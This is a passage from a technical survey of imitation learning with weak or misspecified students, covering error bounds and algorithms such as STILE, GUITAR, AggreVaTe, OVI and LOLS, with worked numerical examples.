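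An algorithm that considers whole episodes might still be too slow to run. The analysis of this question uses a simplified language model in which the probability of each next token depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. It assumes that Learning Parities with Noise is hard. In this problem, a program receives random strings of bits, each labeled according to whether a secret subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones, but some labels are wrong. The problem is hard if no reasonably fast program can distinguish these labels from coin tosses. Some cryptographic schemes rely on the same assumption.

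Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a constant ratio for the simplified model, or even certain ratios that grow more slowly than any power of H. The result doesn't rule out a ratio of √H, which is about 32 when H is a thousand tokens, and it doesn't cover learners that can read the teacher's probabilities. For a vocabulary of two tokens, an algorithm that learns in blocks of K tokens achieves a ratio of order H/K, but its running time rises steeply with K.

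### From distance to return

If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the loss in return with unlimited data is at most of order

√(C_apx × squared Hellinger distance of the best copy)

With a squared distance of 0.0001 and H = 1,000, a ratio of 1 gives a loss of order 0.01, or one percentage point if the reward is 1 for a correct answer. A ratio of H gives a loss of about 0.32. So for the same policy class and teacher, the guarantee can be useful or very weak, depending on the training algorithm.

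For a deterministic teacher the square root disappears. The two losses are then of order 0.0001 and 0.1, leaving out constants.

These guarantees are designed for students that can almost match their teacher. In the ledge example, the best copy's squared distance is 0.819 and no student's can exceed 2, so every student satisfies a guarantee with a ratio of 2.5. Rohatgi and colleagues question whether this way of measuring misspecification suits large language models, whose distance from the text they learn from may never be small. They also note that the measure can be too pessimistic when the developer knows something about the reward. For example, the developer may know that the robot only has to arrive unhurt and earns nothing for using the ledge itself.

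### A tournament with known dynamics

Every one of a student's episodes can differ from the teacher's even if the student almost always acts as the teacher would. Suppose the student takes one harmless alternative action in every episode of 1,000 decisions. The total variation distance between the student's and the teacher's distributions over episodes is then 1, but only one in a thousand state-action pairs has changed.

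Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use this looser comparison in STILE (Scheffé Tournament Imitation Learning). STILE assumes the developer knows the environment's dynamics well enough to calculate how often each candidate policy would visit each state and take each action there. STILE has three steps.

1. For each pair of policies in the class, find the test that best tells them apart. A test gives every pair of a state and an action a score between −1 and 1.
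2. Compare each candidate's average score on every test with the average for the teacher's recordings.
3. Choose the candidate whose largest discrepancy is smallest.

The researchers state the result for tasks without a fixed end. Writing H for the effective length of such a task, the loss in return is at most

3H × (distance of the best student) + order of H × √(log(|Π|/δ) / N)

where N is the number of recorded states. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the student's and the teacher's frequencies for each pair of a state and an action. For the student with one harmless change it is 0.002, so with H = 1,000 the first term is 6 out of a possible 1,000. With a log term of 50 and a million recorded states, the second term is about 7, ignoring constants.

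STILE evaluates each candidate on the states that candidate would visit. Liu and colleagues do the same with whole episodes in their work on reverse KL divergence. DAgger's ε_N instead measures every policy on the states the students visited during training.

Like the ρ-estimator, STILE has to compare every pair of policies, so it can't train a neural network. It would also choose the ledge over the detour, because its guarantee covers every bounded reward, including one for standing on the ledge, and the detour would do badly under that reward.

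### Finding the student with the best return

A more ambitious guarantee would compare the student's return with the highest return any policy in its class can earn. On the ledge, this would mean a loss close to 2. Theorists call such a guarantee agnostic because it does not assume that the class contains a perfect policy.

*When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows how many queries a learner can need when the teacher lies outside the policy class. The learner sees rewards, which total between 0 and 1, and can query a simulator for the result of any action in any state. It can also query the teacher for the value of an action, which is more information than DAgger receives. Yet for any horizon H and any number C up to 2^H, there is a class of C policies for which the learner needs on the order of C queries, either to the simulator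 or to the teacher, to come within ¼ of the best return in the class. C can be about a million for H = 20 and about a billion for H = 30.

Suppose a teacher can open a locked door with a fingerprint, but the student can't and has to enter a code of 20 binary digits. At almost every point, the teacher advises using the fingerprint reader, and all actions have the same value because the teacher can still open the door afterwards. The student therefore gets almost no information about the code and has to try up to about a million combinations.

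One of the students in this example earns exactly as much as the teacher, but it is hard to find. For the theorem, in which the teacher is optimal, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise points out that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a small loss merely because some policy in the class earns nearly the teacher's return. But if the class contains the teacher's policy, the teacher's answers remove the dependence on C.

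A useful guarantee therefore needs an assumption that connects the teacher's demonstrations to the rewards the student can get. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proposes the assumption, for language models, that responses to which the teacher gives higher probability also tend to have higher rewards. A student can then improve by favouring such responses among those it can write. This assumption fails in the ledge example because the teacher gives the student's best route zero probability.

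### Policy completeness

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues assume approximate policy completeness, which means the student can improve its own behaviour nearly as much as any policy could, even if it cannot copy the teacher's actions. Viano and colleagues instead relax the requirement that the student can represent the teacher's policy, and assume it can represent the teacher's value function.

The completeness error is the difference between two average improvements on a policy π from the class, for the worst choice of π and reward function r. An improvement is the gain in π's return from changing its action at one state and following π afterwards, and both averages are over the states the teacher visits. The first average uses the best action at each state. The second is the largest average improvement that a single policy in the class can achieve.

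For example, suppose the best action would gain 4 at half of the teacher's states and nothing at the rest. If the best student can gain only 3 at the first half, the error for that policy and reward is 0.5. If a student can't take the best action but can take another that is just as good, its error there is zero. Differences from the teacher that don't affect the return therefore don't add to the completeness error, though they do raise the rate of disagreement with the teacher.

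The GUITAR algorithm learns from the teacher's recorded demonstrations and from practice in the environment, without querying the teacher. It alternates between two steps.

1. **Update the reward.** Move towards a reward function that gives the teacher's recordings a higher score than the students trained so far.
2. **Update the student.** Train it to earn that reward. Practice episodes start from a chosen set of states, and the theoretical version works backwards from the last decision to the first.

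This approach, which infers a reward from behaviour and then trains on it, is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The true reward has to belong to the set 𝓡 of reward functions that the algorithm considers. With rewards between 0 and 1 per decision, unlimited recordings and practice from the teacher's states, the average return of the students satisfies

J(teacher) − J(students) ≤ H × ε_Π + H² × ε + H × √(log|𝓡| / n)

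- **H × ε_Π** is the misspecification error, where ε_Π is the completeness error. More practice doesn't reduce it.
- **H² × ε** is the optimisation error, where ε describes how accurately each training step solves its problem. More practice reduces it, and setting ε to 1/H makes the term equal to H.
- **H × √(log|𝓡| / n)** comes from having to learn the reward. It shrinks as the number of rounds, n, increases.

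With H = 100, ε_Π = 0.05, ε = 0.0001, a million reward functions and 10,000 rounds, the terms are 5, 1 and 3.7, so the students lose at most 9.7 out of a possible 100. Having only N recorded states adds a term of order H × √(log(|𝓡|/δ) / N), which is about 1.3 when N = 100,000 and δ = 0.05.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues emphasise that the misspecification term grows only linearly with the horizon. This is true if ε_Π stays constant as H grows, but ε_Π can be as large as H, which makes the term quadratic again. ε_Π is also difficult to measure because it involves the worst policy and the worst reward in their respective classes.

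No policy in the student's class can match the teacher's safe steps on the ledge, so each of the ten steps adds to the completeness error. Under the true reward, the misspecification term is 32.6, exactly what the student loses by copying. The algorithm can do much better than this bound. Working backwards, it finds that the ledge is worth −32.6 to this student and the detour −2, so it takes the detour. It does this only if the learned reward penalises falls without rewarding the ledge itself. A developer can therefore use the choice of 𝓡 to add knowledge about the task that the teacher's actions don't reveal.

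Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also acknowledge that policy completeness doesn't account for the difficulty of tasks that resemble a cliff, where no policy can recover after a mistake. The recoverability constant u in DAgger's bound does, but it describes the teacher's ability to recover. They consider it an open question whether u is the right measure for a student that can't do what the teacher does.

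### Where practice should start

A student that starts practice from states the teacher visits needs much less exploration, because it doesn't have to discover how to reach the interesting parts of the task. FILTER, an earlier algorithm, uses this approach. It works well for a student that can match the teacher, but a weaker student may have trouble at the start or end of the episode.

The student may be unable to reach a state that the teacher visits. For example, a humanoid robot might learn to complete a backflip from the halfway point without ever being able to get there. The student may also reach the state but be unable to continue as the teacher would. A robot arm without a sense of touch might bring a peg close to a hole and then fail to insert it. In both cases, the student practises behaviour it will never use and may neglect states it does visit.

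Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that practice should cover the states visited by the best policy the student can carry out. Nobody knows that policy in advance, but other data may cover similar states, such as recordings of a robot with the same body doing the task imperfectly. They measure how well the data covers the policy's states with a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio, across all states, of how often the policy visits a state to how often the data does. If the policy spends 10% of its time in a doorway and the data only 2%, the coefficient is at least 5, and if the data never includes the doorway, the coefficient is infinite.

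The theory supports using extra data in fewer cases than the argument suggests. The bound multiplies the completeness error by the smaller of two factors, one for the teacher's recordings alone and one for the combined data. Suppose the policy and reward classes each have a million members, and the data includes 50 states from the teacher and 100,000 from other sources. The combined data then gives the smaller factor only if the coverage coefficient is below about 1.75. With 5,000 states from the teacher, the coefficient must be below about 1.06. The experiments show a much larger benefit.

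The first experiment used a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, in a small maze. The teacher reached the goal through one corridor. A block closed that corridor in the student's maze, so the student had to take another, where the highest possible reward was 0.9 instead of 1. All the interactive methods used the same underlying algorithm and differed in where practice began. One started at the normal starting point, FILTER from the teacher's states, and GUITAR from states of a policy that had learned to solve the student's maze. GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved the task.

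This experiment also shows why the reward class matters. The learned reward could depend only on the ant's position along one axis of the maze, so progress through either corridor counted equally. A reward that depended on the full position could have penalised the student for taking the only open route.

In a milder version, the student's episodes ended after 50 steps, so it never reached the second half of the maze. GUITAR learned faster than FILTER in this version, but by a smaller margin.

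In a second set of experiments, the ant and a humanoid had to imitate teachers with different bodies. The ant's leg segments were 38% larger than its teacher's, and one of the humanoid's thighs was 50% larger. Several joints also had a different range of motion. FILTER couldn't be used because the student's body doesn't fit into the teacher's poses. GUITAR learned faster than the method that used the normal starting point, and behaviour cloning did poorly throughout.

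In both sets of experiments, GUITAR's starting states came from a policy already trained to perform well under the student's restrictions. A developer who had such a policy would hardly need imitation. The results are good evidence that the starting states matter, but weaker evidence that imperfect data from ordinary sources would help as much. In a larger maze, starting from only the shorter recorded episodes worked about as well as starting from all of them, while starting from only the longer ones failed, so full coverage may be unnecessary if the data includes the right states.

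### What each result assumes

| Method | Data and access | Multiplier on the misspecification error | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss cloning | Recordings | H × log W / δ | Practical |
| The same, with several students and a final comparison | Recordings | H × log W | Practical |
| Smoothed log loss | Recordings with the teacher's probabilities | H × log(Hn) / δ | Probably practical |
| ρ-estimator | Recordings | Constant | Impractical for large classes |
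| STILE | Recordings and known dynamics | 3H | Impractical for large classes |
| GUITAR | Recordings, practice in the environment and a suitable reward class | H | Practical with standard reinforcement learning |

The multipliers can't be compared directly because they apply to different errors. For the four cloning methods, the multiplier applies to the squared Hellinger distance between episode distributions, and the result still has to be converted to a return. STILE's multiplier applies to a distance between frequencies of states and actions, and GUITAR's applies to the completeness error. A student can have a large error by one measure and none by another. For example, if the student makes one harmless change in every episode, its Hellinger distance from a deterministic teacher is as large as possible, but its completeness error may be zero.

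The smoothed log loss with a final comparison between several students is a sensible choice for a language model that nearly matches its teacher, because it needs only recordings and probabilities that the developer may already have. Practice in the environment is worth the effort for a robot whose body differs from its teacher's, because distances to the teacher are likely to be large.

None of these methods guarantees that the student will take the detour. If a developer can measure true returns, they can train a few different students and compare their returns directly. One student might copy the teacher along the ledge, and another might learn from recordings of a more cautious robot. Jia and colleagues' lower bound grows with the number of policies, so it doesn't prevent this when the list is short. With ten candidates and total rewards between 0 and 1, about 4,800 test episodes for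 each are enough to choose one within 0.05 of the best, with 95% confidence.

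## Asking the teacher for values instead of actions

A student that is too weak to copy every action can still get nearly the teacher's return if it makes its mistakes where they reduce the return only slightly. To do so, it needs to know how much each wrong action reduces the return, which is information that DAgger's labels don't contain.

Two students each make 1,000 decisions on a drive, and neither can avoid sometimes disagreeing with the teacher. If the teacher takes over afterwards, a minor mistake, such as braking a little late, loses 0.01, while a serious one, such as missing a red light, loses 20.

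| | Student E | Student F |
|---|---|---|
| Minor mistakes | 4.9% of its states | 8% of its states |
| Serious mistakes | 0.1% of its states | None |
| DAgger's bound, u × H × disagreement rate | 1,000 (empty) | 1,600 (empty) |
| Actual loss, by the performance difference lemma | 20.5 | 0.8 |

DAgger favours Student E because it disagrees with the teacher less often. A developer who cares about the return would choose Student F.

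### Weighting mistakes by their cost

Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give an extreme example of how DAgger ignores cost. A learner that drives straight off a cliff can imitate the teacher very easily from then on, because the teacher's label is always to go straight. Their algorithm, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), trains on costs instead. It collects each example as follows.

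1. Run the current student up to a randomly chosen decision.
2. Take an exploratory action there, for example one picked at random.
3. Let the teacher act until the end of the episode, and add up the rewards from the exploratory action onward.
4. Store the state, the time, the action and this total.

The total is an estimate of the teacher's Q-value for that action. After each round, the next student trains on all the data collected so far to choose the actions with the highest values. Some methods for extracting decision trees from neural networks weight their examples in a similar way.

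Converted from costs to returns, the guarantee for the best student in the run is

J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ H × (ε_class + ε_regret)

plus a term that shrinks roughly as 1/N over N rounds. The regret ε_regret plays the same role as in DAgger's analysis. The new quantity is ε_class, the average loss of the best policy in the class on the states from the run. The loss at a state is the value of the best action there minus the value of the action the policy chooses. If Student F is the best policy available and makes minor mistakes at 8% of those states, ε_class is 0.0008 and H × ε_class is 0.8. The worst-case constant u has disappeared from the bound. Since the training target is the best action by the teacher's values, and not necessarily the action the teacher would take, the student can also outperform an imperfect teacher.

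Values take more episodes to collect than action labels, however, unless the teacher can report them directly. An episode of 1,000 decisions gives DAgger 1,000 labels but gives AggreVaTe only one value. Learning from sampled values also weakens the guarantee. If the student predicts values by least squares and explores at random, the main term of the bound becomes 2H × √(A × prediction error), where A is the number of actions. With four actions, H = 1,000 and an error of 0.0001, this term is 40, and reducing it to 4 requires an error a hundred times smaller. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and using AggreVaTe only to refine the result.

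### When the teacher's values mislead

The teacher's Q measures how well an action turns out if the teacher takes over afterwards, but the teacher won't take over once the student is in use. On the ledge from the previous section, the teacher would cross safely, so stepping onto the ledge has a value of 0 and the detour has a value of −2. AggreVaTe therefore trains the student to step onto the ledge, where it loses 32.6 on average. Ross and Bagnell describe the same failure with a narrow road between two cliffs and a longer, safer road that the student could have driven.

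In the two-door example, value labels teach the student to look first, because looking is worth 0.9 and opening a door at random is worth only 0.5. But value labels can also mislead the student. Suppose the student can also wait, for a penalty of 0.05, and learns nothing by waiting. The teacher already knows the right door, so it values waiting at 0.95. The student would then prefer waiting to looking, and would wait again at the next decision.

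A second algorithm in the same paper, No-Regret Policy Iteration, avoids this optimism by reversing the roles. Practice starts from states that the developer chooses, for instance those the teacher visits, and after the exploratory action the *student* continues. The student then finds that the detour is better for it than the ledge. For any policy π′ in the class,

J(π′) − J(student) ≤ H × ε_regret + H × Q_max × D

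where Q_max is the largest possible value and D measures how far the starting states are from those that π′ visits. This compares the student with the best policy in its own class, as an agnostic guarantee does, but only if the developer already knows roughly where that policy goes. With H = Q_max = 1,000, even a D of 0.001 makes the last term 1,000. The method also needs rewards for the student's own episodes.

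### Two problems where interaction saves data

AggreVaTe's bound doesn't show how much less data a learner needs when the teacher gives values instead of actions. Foster and colleagues note that earlier theory established only that methods using values are no worse than DAgger. They construct two families of problems in which the learner makes only two decisions, so the data savings don't depend on a long horizon.

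In the first family, the teacher's first action follows a complicated random rule, but its second action is easy to learn. A student with only demonstrations has to learn the complicated rule, while one that can ask questions can get the first action wrong and learn to correct the mistake.

A simplified driving example shows why this takes so few episodes. Trips start in one of 10,000 districts, and in each the teacher takes one of two lanes, with no pattern across districts. A thousand demonstrations cover at most a tenth of the districts. A car in the wrong lane can merge back without loss, but the demonstrations never include this because the teacher is never in the wrong lane. An interactive student that picks lanes at random is in the wrong one half the time, and a single label there teaches it to merge. The chance that it never enters the wrong lane in ten episodes is below 0.1%.

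In general, DAgger matches the teacher's return exactly, with probability 1 − δ, after on the order of log(1/δ) episodes. Any student that learns from demonstrations and must output a policy from its class Π needs a number of episodes proportional to log|Π|, where |Π| is the size of the class.

The second family requires both interaction and values. AggreVaTe, which uses both, again needs on the order of log(1/δ) episodes. Interactive students that see only actions and students that receive demonstrations with the teacher's values attached both need on the order of log|Π|. A teacher can choose among actions in a complicated way even when its values are simple, and learning to act well by those values is then much easier than reproducing the teacher's action probabilities.

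Foster and colleagues call the first example somewhat contrived. In both families, the policy class also contains the teacher, so the results concern the amount of data and don't cover a student that can't represent its teacher.

### When values are simpler than actions

Viano and colleagues drop both value feedback and the assumption that the student can represent the teacher's policy. Their student sees no rewards and receives only the teacher's actions, as in DAgger. They assume instead that the student has a class 𝒬 of candidate value functions that contains the teacher's true Q.

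Representing the teacher's values can be much easier than representing its policy. In one of their examples, the student sees an image of n black or white pixels and has three actions, two of them safe and equally good. The teacher chooses between the safe ones by a rule that depends on the whole image. For n = 20, specifying one policy from a class that contains every possible teacher of this kind takes more than a million bits. But all these teachers have the same value function, which gives ½ to the safe actions and 0 to the unsafe one. A family of functions with two adjustable numbers is enough to represent it. The teachers aren't optimal, because they make a poor choice at the second decision and earn only half the possible reward. Viano and colleagues acknowledge that one very simple policy is optimal throughout the example, so the difficulty comes from representing the teacher's policy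 rather than from the task itself.

If the teacher is optimal, a developer can turn any policy class that contains it into a class of value functions that is no larger. Each policy becomes a function that gives the maximum value to every action the policy might take and 0 to the rest. This conversion fails for an imperfect teacher. Suppose the teacher takes a good action worth 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad one worth 0 with probability 0.1. The function gives both actions the maximum value, so the student takes each half the time and scores 0.4 less than the teacher per decision on average, or 400 less over 1,000 decisions.

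### How OVI works

The algorithm, OVI (On-Policy Value-Based Imitation Learning), starts from the performance difference lemma. Since the student doesn't know which function in 𝒬 is the teacher's Q, it protects itself against all of them:

J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ sum over h of max over Q in 𝒬 of the average of [ Q(s, teacher's action) − Q(s, student's action) ]

The average is over the states the student reaches at decision h. OVI works through the decisions in order and does the following for each.

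1. Run the policies already learned for the earlier decisions, and ask the teacher for its action in each state they reach.
2. Start with a policy that chooses every action with equal probability.
3. Find the function in 𝒬 by which the teacher's labelled actions beat the current policy by the most.
4. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(ηQ), where η is a step size, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
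5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 K times, and use the average of the K policies for this decision.

Training the student one decision at a time fixes the distribution of states before the student learns what to do in them. If all the decisions changed together, each update would also change the states on which the algorithm measures its error.

Suppose a car has to avoid an obstacle. The teacher swerves left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time, and never goes straight. The only function in 𝒬 gives 1 to either swerve and 0 to going straight, and the student starts with a probability of one third for each action. With η = 1, one update reduces the chance of going straight to 16%, and five updates reduce it to 0.3%. The two swerves stay equally likely, so the student never learns the 70/30 split, but this does no harm because both swerves have the same value.

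If 𝒬 also contains one function that rewards only swerving left and another that rewards only swerving right, the student can do as well as the teacher under both only by matching the 70/30 split. The choice of 𝒬 therefore determines which parts of the teacher's behaviour the student has to copy.

### The number of questions

Let Δ be the loss in return that the developer will accept, and let total rewards lie between 0 and R. With probability at least 1 − δ, OVI reaches this target after a number of questions of order

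H⁵ × R⁴ × log A × log(|𝒬|/δ) / Δ⁴

ignoring further logarithms. The size of a policy class appears nowhere in the formula, which is the main appeal of the result. The numbers are nevertheless enormous. With H = 10, R = 1, four actions, a million candidate functions, δ = 0.05 and Δ = 0.1, it gives about 23 billion questions before constants. If a policy class of a million members contained a deterministic teacher, the bound for log-loss cloning would need only about 1,400 demonstrations for the same target. OVI's theorem is thus useful for showing what is possible when no manageable policy class contains the teacher, and much less useful for planning a budget.

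A variant called OVI+ reuses the teacher's labels and collects fresh, unlabelled states to evaluate the student's side of the comparison. This reduces the number of questions to the order of H³ × R² × log(|𝒬|/δ) / Δ², or about 1.7 million in the example, but the student must still run about as many episodes as before. A third version, Q-OVI, reduces both numbers, but it must keep a weight for every function in a fine grid over 𝒬, which makes it impractical for neural networks.

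### Why demonstrations and rewards are not enough

Viano and colleagues also prove that interaction is necessary under their assumption. Their construction can be pictured as a city where, at each junction, one road goes straight to the destination and the other goes into a yard with two gates. Choosing the wrong gate loses 1. The same gate is correct in every yard. The teacher knows which gate it is but always takes the direct road.

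Both roads have the same value for the teacher, because it would choose the correct gate if it entered a yard. Only two value functions are possible, one for each gate that could be correct. A student that derives its actions from these functions has no reason to prefer the direct road, so it enters the yard half the time. The demonstrations never show a gate, so in at least one of the two possible cities the student chooses the wrong gate at least half the time it enters the yard. Its average loss in that city is at least ¼, however many demonstrations it has.

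A student could avoid the yards by memorising the teacher's road at every junction. But if the city has X rarely visited junctions and the direct road differs from one to another, any method that uses only demonstrations needs more than X/(32Δ) demonstrations. With X = 10,000 and Δ = 0.1, that is more than 3,125, even though 𝒬 has only two members. OVI solves the problem by asking the teacher a single question inside a yard.

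Demonstrations can suffice if the teacher visits all the states that matter to the student often enough. Viano and colleagues prove this for optimal teachers and SPOIL, an existing method that learns values from recordings, but they don't consider the condition easy to satisfy.

With the reward function alone, the student may still need many episodes. Suppose there are X starting points, each with two unmarked roads, one to a warehouse that earns 1 and one to a dead end that earns 0. The student knows what each place earns but not which road leads where. Even with interactive labels, it needs at least X/(8Δ) episodes, or 12,500 for X = 10,000 and Δ = 0.1, because it has to visit most of the starting points.

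The teacher's value function contains the missing information, since it gives a higher value to the correct road. But 𝒬 needs 2^X functions to cover every arrangement of roads, which makes log|𝒬| about 6,900. Assuming a small 𝒬 means assuming that most of this information is already known or irrelevant.

For tasks with more than one decision, these results show that the kind of data a student needs depends on what it can represent. If it can represent the teacher's policy, it can learn efficiently from either demonstrations or interactive labels. If it can represent only the teacher's value function, interactive labels are enough in general, but demonstrations are not. If it can represent only the reward, neither is enough. Learning is "efficient" here if the amount of data grows at most polynomially with the horizon, the inverse of the accepted loss and the logarithm of the class's size.

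Text generation is an exception to the result about rewards, because the student already knows which state follows each token. Viano and colleagues suggest using OVI to learn value functions for text token by token, but they leave open whether this would work in practice. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the factor H⁵ alone is 10¹⁵.

### Experiments with shrinking networks

Viano and colleagues tested a simplified OVI on four control tasks from Gymnasium, a standard library of simulated environments. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot), swinging up a pendulum (Pendulum) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). Each teacher was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. The students also had two hidden layers, with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 units in each. For CartPole, which has four inputs and two actions, a standard network with 64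 units per hidden layer has about 4,600 parameters, and one with 2 units per hidden layer has 22.

Cloning and SPOIL received ten recordings from the teacher. DAgger and OVI received ten rounds of labels on the student's own episodes. The researchers repeated every run with 50 random seeds.

With student networks of width 64, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks, but both got worse as the students shrank. OVI had the best results overall and still performed well at width 2. SPOIL generally got worse faster than OVI. Its theory requires the student class to contain the value function of every policy SPOIL might produce, and a small network can represent the teacher's value function more easily than all of these.

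The reason for OVI's advantage differed between tasks. On CartPole and Acrobot, both value-based methods clearly beat cloning and DAgger, so learning values mattered most. On Pendulum and LunarLander, the two interactive methods did best, so much of the gain came from labeling the states the student itself visited.

The experiments support the idea more than they test the theorem. The simplified version uses one policy for all decisions, whereas the theorem uses a separate policy for each. It also makes 50 updates per round, while the proof requires about 500,000 per decision even in the small example above. OVI did better in the experiments when it trained on a mixture of the teacher's states and the student's. The researchers used network width as a stand-in for capacity and didn't check whether the narrow networks could represent the teacher's values.

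### Why the earlier lower bounds still hold

The previous section described lower bounds for students whose policy class doesn't contain the teacher. The bound of Rohatgi and colleagues concerns how closely the student can match the teacher's distribution over episodes, and OVI has no guarantee about that match. The agnostic lower bound of Jia and colleagues applies to a learner that competes with the best policy in a fixed class. OVI has no such class. It builds its policies from value functions and can give any probability to any action.

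OVI's theorem doesn't cover students who can't take some of the teacher's actions. For the door that opens with a fingerprint or a code, OVI would return a policy that uses the fingerprint reader, which doesn't help a student without the right fingerprint. The theorem also doesn't cover most cases where the student lacks information that the teacher has. In the two-door example, the value of opening the left door is 1 or 0 depending on a fact the student can't see, so no function of the student's inputs equals the teacher's Q. Hidden information is harmless only when it affects the teacher's choice of action but not the values, as with the pixels in the earlier example.

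The theorem is most relevant to a student with too few parameters, but it doesn't show that a small network can store the resulting policy, which is an average of many policies built from sums of value functions. Viano and colleagues also leave open what happens when 𝒬 contains only an approximation of the teacher's Q, which is probably the usual case for a weak student.

### Matching the return without matching the behaviour

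A student that is free to differ from the teacher can match the teacher's return without learning to behave like the teacher. Viano and colleagues compared OVI with DAgger on an artificial problem like the city with yards, where very many policies are optimal. DAgger has to learn which of them the teacher follows, and its return improved slowly. OVI closed the gap in return much faster. However, the total variation distance between the student's and teacher's distributions over episodes fell under DAgger and stayed constant under OVI.

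A reviewer therefore can't assume that a student trained this way behaves like its teacher. Suppose a delivery robot's teacher always takes the north corridor, and the student always takes an equally fast south corridor that passes a laboratory. The return gap is 0 and the total variation distance is 1. A reviewer who approved the teacher after watching it in the north corridor would have learned nothing about how the student behaves near the laboratory. A small total variation distance would have limited the return gap under any bounded reward, including one with an unwritten penalty for entering the laboratory.

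OVI's guarantee covers fewer rewards. The algorithm doesn't use the reward, and the proof requires only that the teacher's Q for that reward belong to 𝒬, so the guarantee holds simultaneously for every reward that meets this condition. A developer who wants the student to avoid the laboratory as reliably as the teacher does can add a value function to 𝒬 that penalises entering it. Each addition gives the student more to match. If 𝒬 contained every function, the student would have to reproduce the teacher's action probabilities in the states it visits, and OVI would lose its advantage over copying.

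## Allowing for a teacher that makes mistakes

Every bound so far compares the student with its teacher. If the teacher earns 90 out of a possible 100 and the bound is 5, the student earns at least 85. The student may then be 15 points below the best possible policy, with only 5 of those points due to imperfect copying. The remedy for the other 10 depends on why the teacher lost them, which can't be determined from the bound.

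### Three kinds of fault

A teacher may act slightly worse than it could in every situation. For example, a driver may always brake too early. The bounds still hold, but a student that copies this driver perfectly also brakes too early. More labels bring the student's performance closer to the teacher's 90, but not above it.

A teacher may also make mistakes only in states it never reaches by itself. Suppose the teacher on the two-state road would stay on the shoulder if it were placed there. Its return is still 10, because it never drifts. Student A, which also stays on the shoulder, now disagrees with the teacher at only 6.5% of the states it visits, down from 41%, but it still loses 3.487. The teacher's mistake raises the recoverability constant u from 1 to 9, because a drift at the first decision now forfeits all nine remaining rewards. DAgger's bound for student A rises from 4.14 to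 5.86. Worse, DAgger would now train student B, which steers back, to stay on the shoulder.

Finally, several teachers may disagree, so there is no single return to compare the student with. To the student they look like one teacher that randomises, and copying can combine their actions badly. If one teacher swerves left around an obstacle and another swerves right, a student that averages their steering angles hits the obstacle.

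### Letting the student finish its own attempts

A student can reliably outperform a teacher of the first kind only if it has information beyond the teacher's actions. AggreVaTe also uses rewards, and its student can improve on the teacher, but only by one action at a time. Suppose a robot's teacher always walks around a park. A path through the park would save 5, but the robot would have to take two unfamiliar turns in a row. If the robot takes the first turn and the teacher then takes over, the teacher walks back out and loses 2. The first turn is therefore a mistake according to the teacher's values, so AggreVaTe's student never enters the park.

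*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) addresses this with an algorithm called LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), which repeats four steps.

1. Run the current student up to some decision.
2. Try every available action there.
3. Finish each attempt with the teacher with probability β, and otherwise with the student itself.
4. Train the student to prefer the actions that turned out best.

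Suppose an early student enters the park by mistake and learns the second turning there. With β = ½, half of the later attempts at the first turning gain 5 and half lose 2. The average gain is now 1.5, so the student learns to take the first turning.

Converted from losses to returns, the guarantee for a student picked at random from the N rounds is

β × [J(teacher) − J(student)] + (1 − β) × G ≤ H × δ_N

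G is the sum, over all decisions, of what the student would gain if the best policy in its class made that one decision and the student made the rest. δ_N is the average amount by which the students' choices fall short of the best available action. The theorem holds for a teacher of any quality.

Suppose β = ½ and the right-hand side is 2. Because G is never negative, the student can't be more than 4 below the teacher. If the student matches the teacher, changing single decisions could gain at most 4 in total. If the student is 10 above the teacher, the limit on G rises to 14, so much room for improvement may remain. The right-hand side may also stay above zero with unlimited data, either because the policy class is restricted or because of the mixing itself, since the best action may depend on which policy finishes the episode.

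When G is zero, the student is only at a local optimum. For example, a student that would turn back at the second turning can't gain by changing either decision alone. Even reaching a local optimum can be slow, because Chang and colleagues prove that any method that changes one decision at a time may need on the order of 2^H updates, or about a billion for H = 30.

LOLS coped well with a bad teacher in a test on parsing, where the program finds which other word each word in a sentence depends on. With an optimal teacher, accuracy was 90.7% when the teacher finished every attempt and 90.5% with the mixture. With a teacher that chose arbitrary legal actions, the figures were 75.8% and 89.4%. On a second task, classifying network intrusions, the choice of who finished made no difference.

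LOLS has to return to the same state to try each action, which is easy with text and hard with a robot. A variant needs only one outcome per example, but the part of its error that comes from limited data shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of examples. Cutting that part to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many examples.

### Looking several steps ahead

Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, compare the student with the best possible policy instead of the teacher. They consider tasks without a fixed end, where each reward counts γ times as much as the one before. The student has an estimate of the teacher's values, and this estimate differs by ε from the values of the best policy. Leaving out constants, the results are:

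- **One step ahead.** On some tasks, a method such as AggreVaTe loses at least γε/(1 − γ).
- **k steps ahead.** A student that plans over k decisions loses at most γ^k ε/(1 − γ^k).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, looking one step ahead can lose up to 99. This limit falls to about 9.5 when looking ten steps ahead, 1.5 for fifty and 0.6 for a hundred. In the park example, looking two steps ahead is enough to find the path.

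The THOR algorithm adds to each reward the change in the teacher's value between one state and the next, then uses reinforcement learning to maximise the total over the next k decisions. If the teacher's values are optimal, k = 1 is enough. If they are uninformative, k has to cover the whole task, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore use a rough idea of the teacher's quality to decide how many decisions ahead to search.

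The theorem assumes that a single policy in the class can do as well as possible over k steps from every state. A student with too little capacity may be unable to represent such a policy, so the theorem applies better to a weak teacher than to a weak student.

### Improving without a task reward

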